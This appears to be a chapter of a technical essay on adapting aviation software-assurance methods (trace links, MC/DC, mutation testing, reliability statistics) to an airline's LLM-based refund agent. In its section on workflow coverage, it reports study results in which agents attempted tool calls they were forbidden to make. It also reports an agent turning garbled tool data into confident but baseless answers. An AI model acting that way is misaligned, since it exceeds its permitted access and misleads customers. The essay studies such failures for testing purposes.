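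Collins Aerospace has tried this kind of evidence with the FAA. It built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, to replace an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, the datasets and how it collected them, the training procedure and the test results, and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance. Collins deliberately chose an easy case, in which the network does one narrow job and the algorithm it replaces can presumably supply the right answer for any input.

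The draft standard ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, is meant to make learning assurance a common method for Europe and the United States. Its first issue will go only up to level C and will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples with correct answers, and that don't change in service. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Further documents, with use cases and supporting information, have a target of June 2027.

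EASA's rules on AI are also unfinished. It published its first proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. In June, EASA extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, and took comments until 12 August.

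The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and doesn't cover the trained model enough. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and then show that the deployed system meets them. This objection is even stronger for the airline, because it can test a hosted model but can't inspect how the provider trained it.

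The first issue of ED-324 doesn't cover most large language models anyway, because it excludes reinforcement learning, which developers usually use for part of the training. A later issue could remove that restriction, but the training data would still be a problem. A runway photograph is an example of what the component should do, whereas nobody collected the billions of pages behind a language model as examples of how to handle refunds. Some of those pages probably describe clerks making exceptions to the rules. The closest equivalent would be a set of conversations that the airline writes or selects, each linked to the requirement it illustrates. The airline can use these as tests even if it never trains a model on them.

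### Published rules for model behaviour

Some model developers publish something like high-level requirements for the model itself. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its document around five values, including honesty and care, and retired much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

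That may well be a better way to guide a model, but it makes the documents harder to use as requirements. Testers can easily check whether a refusal is one sentence long, but they may disagree about whether it showed care.

The older, more detailed Model Spec was already difficult to keep consistent. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) splits the release of 18 August 2026 into 405 rules and records each rule's level of authority, when it applies and what the assistant must then do. The release already contained 279 short labels, and OpenAI's public test set groups its prompts by these labels, so OpenAI seems to keep trace links from rules to tests. Xie and colleagues had to add labels for 126 rules that had none, nearly a third of the total.

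They then looked for pairs of rules with the same authority that contradict each other. To report a contradiction, a language model had to give a concrete situation where both rules apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document settles the matter. It examined 32 groups of related rules five times each and reported 13 candidates, of which human reviewers confirmed five:

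- The assistant must obey local law and must tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons, but a law might forbid it to mention the omission.
- It must change nothing in a user's text beyond what the user requested, and code it produces should run. A user may ask only for comments to be added to code that contains a syntax error.
- It must say that fundamental human rights violations are wrong, and must help with creative work without imposing a point of view. A user may want a monologue by a character who defends slavery.
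- It must return only the translation when a program will read the output, and must point out false premises. A developer may submit the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand".
- It may be polite to avoid making certain anxieties worse, but it must not flatter. A parent who has put a child at risk may ask it to say that she isn't a bad mother.

The last of these looks weak by the researchers' own definition, because an assistant can satisfy both rules by not doing what one of them permits. The others are more convincing. OpenAI responded positively and began discussing all five internally. Five is few for 405 rules, but nobody knows how many the method missed. OpenAI's October reorganisation may also have changed some of the passages.

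When Xie and colleagues gave a model the whole document and asked for contradictions, two versions of this approach produced 25 reports, none valid. The full method cost about $56, so the airline could afford to check its own prompts for contradictions with it. For example, "refund delayed passengers without further questions" contradicts "no refund without an identity check" when a delayed passenger asks for money before proving who she is.

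### Do models follow these documents?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It took 118 statements from the three documents and used GPT-4.1 to generate 20 test prompts for each, 2,360 in all. A judge model then assessed whether each response complied. The main measure, three-way consistency, is the share of responses that comply with a company's document when that company's models both write and judge the responses. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

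These figures don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to draw out both good and bad responses. The models and documents are also now old. The Anthropic document dates from 2023, and the Google rules come from a 2022 paper on the chatbot Sparrow. Google's low score may partly reflect rules that nobody trained the newer models to follow.

A trace link can show that a test matches a requirement, but someone still has to check whether the requirement is any good. One of OpenAI's rules for its assistant turned out to be wrong. It required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to stick to generic advice and disclaim expertise. When asked about an emergency, several models gave CPR instructions, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. The models had broken the written rule, but they had presumably done what OpenAI wanted.

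In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used a less direct method. According to Xie and colleagues, Zhang's team put models in situations where two values conflict and treated disagreement between the models as a sign of a possible flaw in the specification. But models can also disagree because they were trained differently, and the method misses any flaw that all the models resolve in the same way.

A company's own document doesn't reliably predict which models will follow it. *BMMS* (2026) tested models against the hard constraints in the December 2025 Model Spec. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model sixteen months older than the document, violated 41.5% of them, and the much newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%. Two Claude models violated 22.0% and 23.2%, although Anthropic had no part in writing the rules. The Claude models may be more cautious in general, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's training had no effect.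 But the airline can't treat a published rule as evidence that the publisher's model obeys it. Outsiders also don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model, so they can't match the requirements to the product.

### Testing every sentence of a prompt

The airline controls its own prompts, and can at least make sure that its tests cover them. Tambon and colleagues propose a way to measure this for prompts that ask a model to write code. They give the example of a booking system that must handle bookings, cancellations, refunds and email notifications. Tests might run every line of the generated code but check only the bookings and cancellations. Prompt Coverage Adequacy therefore counts requirements in the prompt instead of lines of code:

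1. A parser splits the prompt into separate requirements, roughly one per sentence.
2. A language model reads the prompt and a test and gives a probability that the test follows from the prompt. The lower the probability, the higher the model's "surprise".
3. The software increases the model's attention to one requirement and measures the surprise again.
4. If the surprise falls by more than a set threshold, the test covers that requirement.

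Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability. If extra attention to the refund sentence raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, surprise falls from 0.69 to 0.22, which suggests that the test is about refunds. Prompt coverage is the fraction of requirements that at least one test covers.

In one of the paper's examples, a function must average the whole numbers from n to m, and return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty program leaves out the second rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of that program and pass, because the fault is missing code. Prompt coverage shows that neither test covers the second rule, and adding a test for it exposes the fault.

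Tambon and colleagues then used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write extra tests for 156 programs with faults that the existing tests had missed. When they gave the model information about which requirements lacked tests, its new tests detected 49% of the faults in one benchmark and 57% in another, compared with 18% and 24% when they gave it information about which lines of code lacked tests.

The attention measure may explain only part of the result. In the second condition, the model could see the faulty program. Its tests triggered the fault in more than half of the programs but usually failed to flag it, perhaps because the model took the program's wrong answer to be the expected one. This is a good reason to write tests from requirements, however one measures coverage. The experiment also didn't include tests written from the prompt without coverage marks, so it is hard to know how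 much the marks added.

Tambon and colleagues studied short programming tasks, which are unlike an airline's instructions to a refund agent. The effect on code coverage was weaker when a story surrounded the requirements. The method also needs access to a model's attention, which in practice means an open-weight model. For a prompt with 20 rules, a person with a spreadsheet could probably do the job just as well. The measure would be more useful for a prompt of several thousand words that many people have edited.

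### Is a complete document enough?

Zietsman goes further and argues that aviation's rules for specifications, though they fail for the model, carry over to the documents that govern an AI system, such as a system prompt. The document stays fixed while people review it, so they can check whether it defines success, sets limits, explains how to verify the output and states when it needs another review. The last check comes from DO-330, aviation's standard for qualifying software tools, which ends a tool's approval when its operating environment changes unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds.

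Zietsman scored 34 governance documents on seven such properties, and 32 of them got less than half marks. None contained information about when it would need another review, but a team may keep that in its version control or release process, much as aviation uses configuration management. Zietsman also designed the scoring scheme, as the paper acknowledges, and has no data on whether documents with low scores lead to more failures.

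The argument is right about the document but doesn't solve the harder half of the problem. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the case for DO-178C, good requirements support only one of two premises. The other is that the executable properly refines those requirements. Zietsman concedes that a complete document can't constrain what a model does when it runs. The rule about changed conditions is probably the most valuable part for the airline, since the provider may replace the model.

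### Tracing one requirement

The airline's policy is "no refund without an identity check". This is too vague to trace, because it doesn't define a check. A better version is that the agent must not pay a refund unless, in the same conversation, the customer has entered a one-time code that the airline sent to the email address or phone number on the booking. The airline can then record these links:

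| Linked item | What it contains | What the link can show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | A sentence telling the refund agent to ask for the code before discussing payment | The airline has given the model the rule |
| Guard | Code that refuses the refund call unless the harness has matched a code for that booking in this conversation | The refund tool can't pay without a match |
| Guard tests | Calls with no code, a wrong code, a code for another booking, a code from an earlier conversation, and a correct code | The guard works as the requirement says |
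| Conversation tests | Customers who refuse to enter the code, say that a colleague has already checked them, or ask on behalf of a parent | How often the model handles these cases properly |
| Run records | The code match behind each payment, and the versions of the prompt, guard and model | Whether the rule held in real use |
| Incidents | Each payment to the wrong person, with its run record | Whether the requirement was good enough |
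| Model weights | **Missing** | Nothing |

The missing link does little harm to this requirement, because the guard controls the payment. The guard's rule is also exact enough for engineers to write as a formal specification. But the model can still cause other failures. If it never asks for the code, the guard will refuse every honest claim. The model might also tell a stranger where the customer is flying, or announce a refund that the guard then blocks. Each of these failures needs its own requirement. The airline can prevent the disclosure in the harness by keeping the booking details out of the model's input until the code matches.

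The airline also needs to check that the prompt sentence has an effect, since its presence doesn't prove this. It can run the conversation tests with and without the sentence. If the agent asks for the code much less often without it, the link between the sentence and the behaviour is real. If nothing changes, the behaviour comes from somewhere else, perhaps another part of the prompt or the model's training, and a new model might not behave the same way.

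Run records also allow a limited form of backward tracing. Staff can sample conversations and try to link each tool call, and each promise to a customer, to a requirement. The vouchers that nobody asked for would then appear as promises with no requirement. This method can only find behaviour that has already occurred, whereas a reviewer of ordinary code can find an unwanted function before anyone uses it.

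Suppose a man who can still read his former partner's email enters her code and has her refund sent to his own card. The guard, its tests and the run record are correct, so the fault is in the requirement. The airline adds a condition that refunds may only go back to the original method of payment. It then follows the trace links to the prompt sentence, the guard and the tests, and changes each one. If the provider later replaces the model, the guard tests remain valid, but the airline has to run the conversation tests again.

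## Measuring structural coverage

Trace links show the airline which requirements have tests, but the refund agent could pass every test without ever running part of its code. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. It works as well on an agent's harness as on any other program, but it fails on the model, and researchers have been looking for a substitute measure since 2017.

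### Statements, decisions and conditions

Suppose the airline decides that a supervisor may approve refunds above the 300-euro limit. The guard should now pay only if this rule is true:

identity verified AND (under limit OR supervisor approved)

In certification terms, the whole rule is a decision and its three yes-or-no parts are conditions. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain the three measures that aviation uses. They wrote for DO-178B, but DO-178C requires the same measures at the same levels:

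- Statement coverage, for levels A to C: the tests run every statement at least once.
- Decision coverage, for levels A and B: the tests make every decision come out both true and false.
- MC/DC, for level A only: the tests also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

At level D, the tests must cover the high-level requirements, but nobody has to measure which code they run.

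Two tests are enough for decision coverage of the refund rule. In one, a verified customer asks for 120 euros and gets it. In the other, an unverified customer asks for 120 euros and the guard refuses. But if the programmer forgot the limit and wrote only "identity verified", both tests would still pass, and a verified customer could claim 5,000 euros.

MC/DC takes four tests:

| Test | Identity verified | Under limit | Supervisor approved | Correct result |
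|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | pay |
| 2 | no | yes | no | refuse |
| 3 | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | pay |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the identity check, tests 1 and 3 only in the limit, and tests 3 and 4 only in the supervisor's approval. The result changes within each pair, so each condition affects the result on its own. Test 3 would fail if the programmer forgot the limit.

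Testing every combination of three conditions would take only eight tests, but the number doubles with each added condition. A decision with n conditions has up to 2ⁿ combinations, whereas MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues give figures for level A software from five aircraft systems in 1995. Of about 20,000 logical expressions, more than 80% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 independent conditions would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

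### What coverage can find

Structural coverage is a way to check the tests. Testers write tests from the requirements and run them, and only then look at which code the tests didn't execute. That code may reveal a missing test or a missing requirement, or it may be code that shouldn't be there.

Measuring coverage can expose unintended code, such as the line that let one email address exceed the refund limit. No test based on the requirements would use that address, so the coverage report would show that the line never ran.

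This only works if testers don't write tests from the code to raise the score. A tester who reads the suspicious line and adds a test with that email address gets full coverage and hides the problem. Hayhurst and colleagues also warn that such a tester naturally treats whatever the code does as the expected result. No measure of the code can reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, so some researchers also measure coverage of the requirement text.

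Full coverage doesn't show that the code is correct, even at level A. Suppose the programmer writes the refund rule in Python and leaves out the brackets:

verified and under_limit or approved

Python groups the first two conditions together, so a supervisor's approval is now enough to pay someone whose identity nobody has checked. All four tests in the table still pass, and they achieve MC/DC on the faulty code because each condition still changes the outcome within its pair. The fault appears only when an unverified customer has a supervisor's approval. If this case, with a refund over the limit, replaces test 2, the four tests still achieve MC/DC and also find the fault. A tester is more likely to choose this case by thinking about the requirement, which allows no refund without an identity check, than by trying to satisfy the coverage tool.

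### Why code coverage says nothing about weights

A coverage tool is useful when some code runs for certain inputs and not for others. A language model has very little code like that. For each token, the software multiplies numbers by the weights, layer after layer, so a request for a refund and a request for a poem run the same lines of code with different numbers.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports this in networks for tasks such as recognising images, steering cars and detecting malware. For most of the networks tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. The airline could get almost complete code coverage of its model with one customer message without learning how the model treats the next customer.

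MC/DC fails for the same reason. The model may have learned to ask for identification before discussing a refund, but its code contains no decision with "identity verified" as a condition. Some models send each token through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts, so a tool could record which experts the tests used. But experts don't correspond to requirements, so engineers who found an unused one wouldn't know what test to add.

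### Counting neurons instead

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it, and counts as active if that number exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. The single input that ran all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so there seemed to be plenty left to test.

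The tool DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same job and gradually alters an input to make their outputs differ and to activate more neurons. When the outputs differ, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the right answer. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One network for steering a car correctly turned left in one picture but turned right, into a guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

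This success doesn't show that neuron coverage is useful, because the search also looked for disagreement. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes a similar objection to such coverage measures. Inputs that fool a network occur throughout the space these measures divide into regions, so a search designed to fool the network will find errors, and the high coverage may have little to do with it. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

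Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that raising neuron coverage made tests less effective. The tests found fewer defects, used less natural inputs and produced a more lopsided mix of predictions.

Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to neural networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that can calculate six coverage measures, including one based on MC/DC. In one version, switching between two inputs must flip the sign of one neuron while the others in its layer keep theirs, and a neuron in the next layer must then flip too. This copies the form of MC/DC but loses its purpose, because nobody has said what should follow from a neuron's sign, whereas the airline knows what "supervisor approved" means and what should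 follow from it.

Most of this work concerned images, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, Llama 2 and T5. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added slightly altered copies. Some alterations, such as "Htow" for "How", left the model's answer unchanged, while others, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made it wrong. If coverage were a good sign of errors, the alterations that caused errors should have raised it much more than those that didn't. On average, the difference was only about 0.3 percentage points.

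Some of the measures were already near their maximum before any search for errors. At a low threshold, for example, the original texts alone activated every neuron in BERT. Using coverage to guide the search for misleading texts brought a small gain, given as 4.56% in the paper's abstract and 3.35% in its introduction.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It generally rose when the texts were more spread out (in 26 of 33 set-ups) or more evenly balanced between categories (in 30 of 33). But Ren and colleagues call coverage measures "largely a placebo" for revealing errors, and question whether they justify the computation they require on large models. The airline probably couldn't use them anyway, because it can't access a hosted model's neurons. It can check the variety of its tests with less computation by listing the topics, languages and kinds of customer they include.

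### How well developers test the harness

The harness is ordinary code, so the usual coverage measures apply. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied them to ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw and OpenHands. They focused on the harness code that depends on the model's output. In the refund agent, this would include the code that reads a tool call and the guard that checks it, but not the code that loads the settings at startup.

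On average, the developers' own tests ran 44.27% of the lines in this code and 41.18% of its branches, the alternative routes at each decision point. Tests for the coding agent Kimi Code ran 92.83% of the lines, while tests for the research agent RD-Agent ran 5.39%. Even Kimi Code would need more work to meet level C, the lowest level that requires statement coverage.

These figures don't show whether the tests would detect a fault, so Xiong and colleagues used mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

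The simpler guard, without supervisors, refuses a refund if it would bring the booking's total refunds above 300 euros. A mutant might also refuse totals of exactly 300 euros. Tests with totals of 120 and 450 euros satisfy MC/DC for this comparison, since it has only one condition, but they give the same results on the original and the mutant. A test with a total of exactly 300 euros kills it. Another mutant might ignore earlier refunds, and a test where a customer asks for 200 euros after receiving 200 would kill that one. A few mutants behave like the original, so no test can kill them and a perfect score may be impossible.

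The average mutation score in the ten harnesses was 33.60%. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and about another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the fault. A coverage report does not show this second group. For a refund guard of a few lines, the airline could examine every surviving mutant by hand and either add a test or explain why the change makes no difference.

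Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 decision points in the harnesses. The sample included only 30 policy guards, and the tests covered every outcome for half of them, compared with 14% of the decision points that coordinate agents. Guards are easier to test because they tend to have clear inputs and a clear answer. A handover may depend on the whole conversation so far, so the airline's triage code will probably need more work than its refund limit.

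To improve coverage, Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for harness code that the existing tests miss. It gives the model details of what the parts of the harness require from each other, such as which fields a tool call must contain. They tried it on recent releases of the same agents, targeting 100 functions in each codebase. The tests exposed 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs by the time of the paper. Generating the tests cost about $82.

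One bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its harness saves a history of the agent's actions and is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets first. The code looked for secrets in text and in simple lists, but not in lists inside other lists. A generated test put a fake credential in a nested list and found it in the saved file. The same mistake in the airline's harness could leave customers' one-time codes in its run records, however well the model behaved.

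But HarnessTester misses most bugs. It found 43 of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, even though Xiong and colleagues told it which functions or classes to test. The best general-purpose tools they compared it with found two. HarnessTester is therefore a good source of extra tests, but the airline couldn't treat a clean result as evidence that its harness has no bugs.

### Replacing the model with scripted replies

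To test the harness thoroughly, a tester has to see how it handles unusual model output, but a real model may not produce that output on demand. The tester could ask the refund agent for 301 euros a hundred times without getting it to make the call. Programmers usually solve this by mocking the model, which means replacing it with a stand-in that accepts the same requests and returns replies the tester wrote beforehand.

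*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how BMW and Amazon Web Services test the structure of agents' behaviour. Their method combines scripted model replies, run records and automatic checks on those records. In one test of a driver-assistance agent, a customer wants winter tyres. Scripted replies take the agent through a greeting and a check of the vehicle, and then the real model takes over. The test passes if the run record shows that the agent looked for available appointments and booked one with the right details, regardless of how it worded its reply.

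Checking the tool call instead of the wording also makes it easier to test an agent in several languages. A tester can translate "my new phone number is…" into German and check that the agent still saves the same number. The tester doesn't have to judge the German reply, but this means a rude or confusing reply would pass.

The tests for the driver-assistance agent reached 96% combined statement and branch coverage. That is far above the average in the harness study, but the measured code had only 136 statements. Kohl and colleagues report that the method made failures easier to diagnose and tests cheaper to run. They acknowledge that this is a qualitative judgement, and they didn't compare projects that used the method with projects that didn't.

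Scripted replies are a very good way to test the airline's guard. The stand-in can request a refund of 301 euros, a negative amount, two refunds at once, or a refund with no amount. It can also call a tool that doesn't exist or return text that the harness can't read. These tests take almost no time and give the same result on every run, so the airline can repeat them after each change to the harness. They also remain valid when the provider replaces the model, as long as the new one uses the same format.

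That condition matters because a script is useful only if a real model could produce something similar or the harness is supposed to cope with it anyway. Xiong and colleagues checked 50 cases in which HarnessTester appeared to detect an old bug, and seven were false alarms. In one, the test left a required field out of a tool call and expected the harness to manage without it, though nobody had promised that it would. Xiong and colleagues credit Kimi Code's high coverage partly to shared helper code that builds realistic replies, so developers don't each have to invent their own. The airline could copy replies from its run records and replace them when the model's format changes.

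Scripted replies leave the model untested. A script can show that the harness pays 120 euros correctly when the model requests it, but not that the model would request 120 euros for the customer who never got her extra legroom. The model might instead offer her a voucher, ask for the same receipt three times, or hand her to the seat-booking agent. Kohl and colleagues also warn against replacing too much. A test that uses stand-ins for the model, the booking database and the payment system shows little about whether the real ones work together.

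### Covering tools and handovers

Even full coverage of the harness wouldn't show whether a customer who wants a refund ever reaches the refund agent. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that code coverage misses choices such as which tool an agent uses and when it delegates. They add that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs, so each project relies on its own judgement.

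*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) proposes measuring how much of an agent system's declared structure the tests cover. It draws this structure as a graph whose points are agents and tools. The lines show which tools each agent may use, which tools it must not use, and which agents can hand over to each other. Every agent and every line is an obligation, meaning that at least one test must exercise it.

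Their main example is OpenAI's public airline code, the basis of the invented airline's agent. It has 13 obligations, and adding the refund agent raises the number to 22:

| Type of obligation | OpenAI's example | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | 3 | 4 |
| Allowed tools | 2 | 3 |
| Forbidden tools | 4 | 9 |
| Handovers | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 22 |

Four agents and three tools make 12 possible agent-tool pairs, of which three are allowed and nine are forbidden. The triage agent can hand over to each of the three others, and each can hand back, which makes six handovers. In general, a triage agent with n specialists, each with one tool of its own, has n² + 4n + 1 obligations, of which n² are forbidden pairs. With ten specialists, that would be 100 out of 141, so most of the testing would cover tool use that should never happen.

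Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried the method on ten workflows built with OpenAI's toolkit. For each obligation, a language model wrote a customer message meant to trigger it without naming the agent or tool. If the message failed, the model was shown what had happened and tried again, up to five attempts in total. The tools were fakes that only recorded the calls.

In one workflow, the goal was to make a general assistant hand over to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three messages asked for help in Spanish, and the assistant answered them itself. It handed over after the fourth message suggested connecting the customer with someone who could help in Spanish. This satisfies the obligation but mainly shows that the handover is possible. Customers who don't know that a Spanish-speaking assistant exists may never reach it.

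| What the test tried to trigger | Ten workflows | OpenAI's airline example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses its allowed tool | 45 of 65 | 2 of 2 |
| One agent hands over to another | 31 of 41 | 4 of 4 |
| An agent tries to use a forbidden tool | 23 of 248 | 0 of 4 |

The paper's abstract gives different totals for the first two rows, 54 of 75 and 36 of 48. The figures above count one run of each type of test on each of the ten workflows, and they match the paper's list of obligations, which adds up to 403. The abstract also gives 403 as the overall total, but its figures for these two rows would raise the sum to 420. The paper doesn't explain which runs the higher figures count, and they may be left over from an earlier version. The success rates are similar with either set of figures.

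The 23 forbidden calls are failures by the agents, so a lower number is better. In one workflow, a request for recent viral posts led a social media agent to try a web search it wasn't allowed to make. For the other 225 pairs, the test writer failed to provoke the intended call in five attempts, which doesn't prove that the agent would never make it.

The zero for the airline example is also slightly misleading. While the test writer was trying to tempt the seat-booking agent into using the question-answering tool, the triage agent tried to use it. This was also forbidden, but it didn't count because the test was for a different pair of agent and tool. The total of 23 may therefore leave out other forbidden calls.

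These were single runs in which GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, both wrote the messages and ran the agents. Another run, or a stronger model in either role, could give different numbers. Most of the workflows were demonstrations or research projects, not systems in commercial use.

Covering the graph doesn't show that the agent gives good answers. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the fake tools in the airline example return garbled data, the agent passed their test because it called the right tool, didn't crash and didn't show the customer an internal error. But in some of its replies it turned the garbled data into plausible-looking information, so a customer could have received a confident but baseless answer about her seat.

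The airline can handle its nine forbidden pairs more reliably in the harness, which can offer each sub-agent only its own tool and refuse any other call. Nine tests, each using a scripted reply in place of the model's to attempt one forbidden call, would show whether the harness refuses them all. The result wouldn't depend on how well a test writer can persuade the model to attempt the call. The other 13 obligations need the real model, because they depend on whether it correctly identifies what a customer wants. One successful message for each would show that every agent, tool and handover can work, but not how often the triage agent sends an angry customer with a valid refund claim to the wrong place.

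## Replacing one test run with many

Testers of certified software assume that a test that passes once will pass again. The output of an airline's refund agent varies between runs, so one pass shows only that the agent can get the case right. To find out how often it does, the airline has to run the test many times, count the failures and give a range for the true failure rate.

Suppose testers run 600 refund conversations and six go wrong. The observed failure rate is 1%, but another 600 conversations might have produced three failures or eleven. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty:

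(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting range is 0.5% to 2.2%. At 10,000 refund decisions a day, that is about 46 to 216 wrong decisions.

### What a clean record supports

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so testers can reject any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The limit is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

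(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 22 | below 12.7% |
| 100 | below 3.0% |
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |

The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this agent's failure rate is below 1%. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, fewer than one in 20 sets of 300 runs would have no failures.

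Testers need 299 runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is "below 1%", or 473 runs if one fails. If run 250 fails and they fix the prompt, they have to restart the count, because the first 250 runs tested a different agent.

For the airline, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would mean less than one wrong refund decision a day on average. Running 30,000 test conversations is feasible, but someone has to decide whether each one went well. At two minutes per conversation, that would take staff 1,000 hours. A second model could do some of the judging, but its mistakes would weaken the claim about the failure rate. If it misses half of all failures, then finding none in 30,000 conversations supports only the claim that the rate is below 2 in 10,000.

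### Why testing can't reach one failure in a billion hours

For software that runs continuously, the same calculation works with hours instead of runs. To support a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, aviation's limit for catastrophic failure conditions, a program would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without failing.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail on average about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

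Engineers can use the fall in a program's failure rate as bugs are fixed to predict when it will be good enough, but reaching that point can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear. An agent's failure rate may not follow such a trend, since a new sentence in the prompt can fix one conversation and spoil another.

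Butler and Finelli found an exception for software that receives inputs rarely but runs quickly in tests. If software handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target would take only 16 days. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it. The exception may help the airline test its agent on unusual requests. If one customer a day asks about a child travelling alone, the agent would take ten years to meet 3,650 such customers, but testers could run that many conversations in an afternoon.

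Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with new evidence. Suppose engineers start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and the software then runs for t hours without failing. It has only a one-half chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds on the next thousand, which is far from a claim about a billion. A much stronger claim needs strong evidence from outside testing, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers could supply it.

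Later work has looked for cases where such evidence exists. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

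Rushby's idea of possibly perfect software gives one way to use prior evidence. Suppose engineers have read and analysed the airline's refund guard and are 90% sure that it is perfect. They then run 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. If the guard has a flaw that often matters, the tests would probably have exposed it. If the flaw hardly ever matters, it adds little risk. The worst case lies in between, at a failure rate of about 1 in 3,000, which has a 37% chance of surviving the tests. Even then, the chance that the guard fails on its next use is only about 1 in 76,000:

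(0.1 × 0.37 × 1/3,000) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 1/76,000

The result depends heavily on the 90%, which is an invented figure. The argument doesn't extend to the model, which makes mistakes in testing. By counting its runs, the airline can support a rate of 1 in 1,000 or perhaps 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in a billion.

### Succeeding every time

A per-run success rate can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If the refund agent handles a case correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it does so eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Researchers call this measure pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. It became well known through τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service tasks for shops and airlines. As Huo and colleagues note, τ-bench checks the state that the agent leaves behind as well as its final output, so an agent that replies politely but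 makes the wrong booking still fails.

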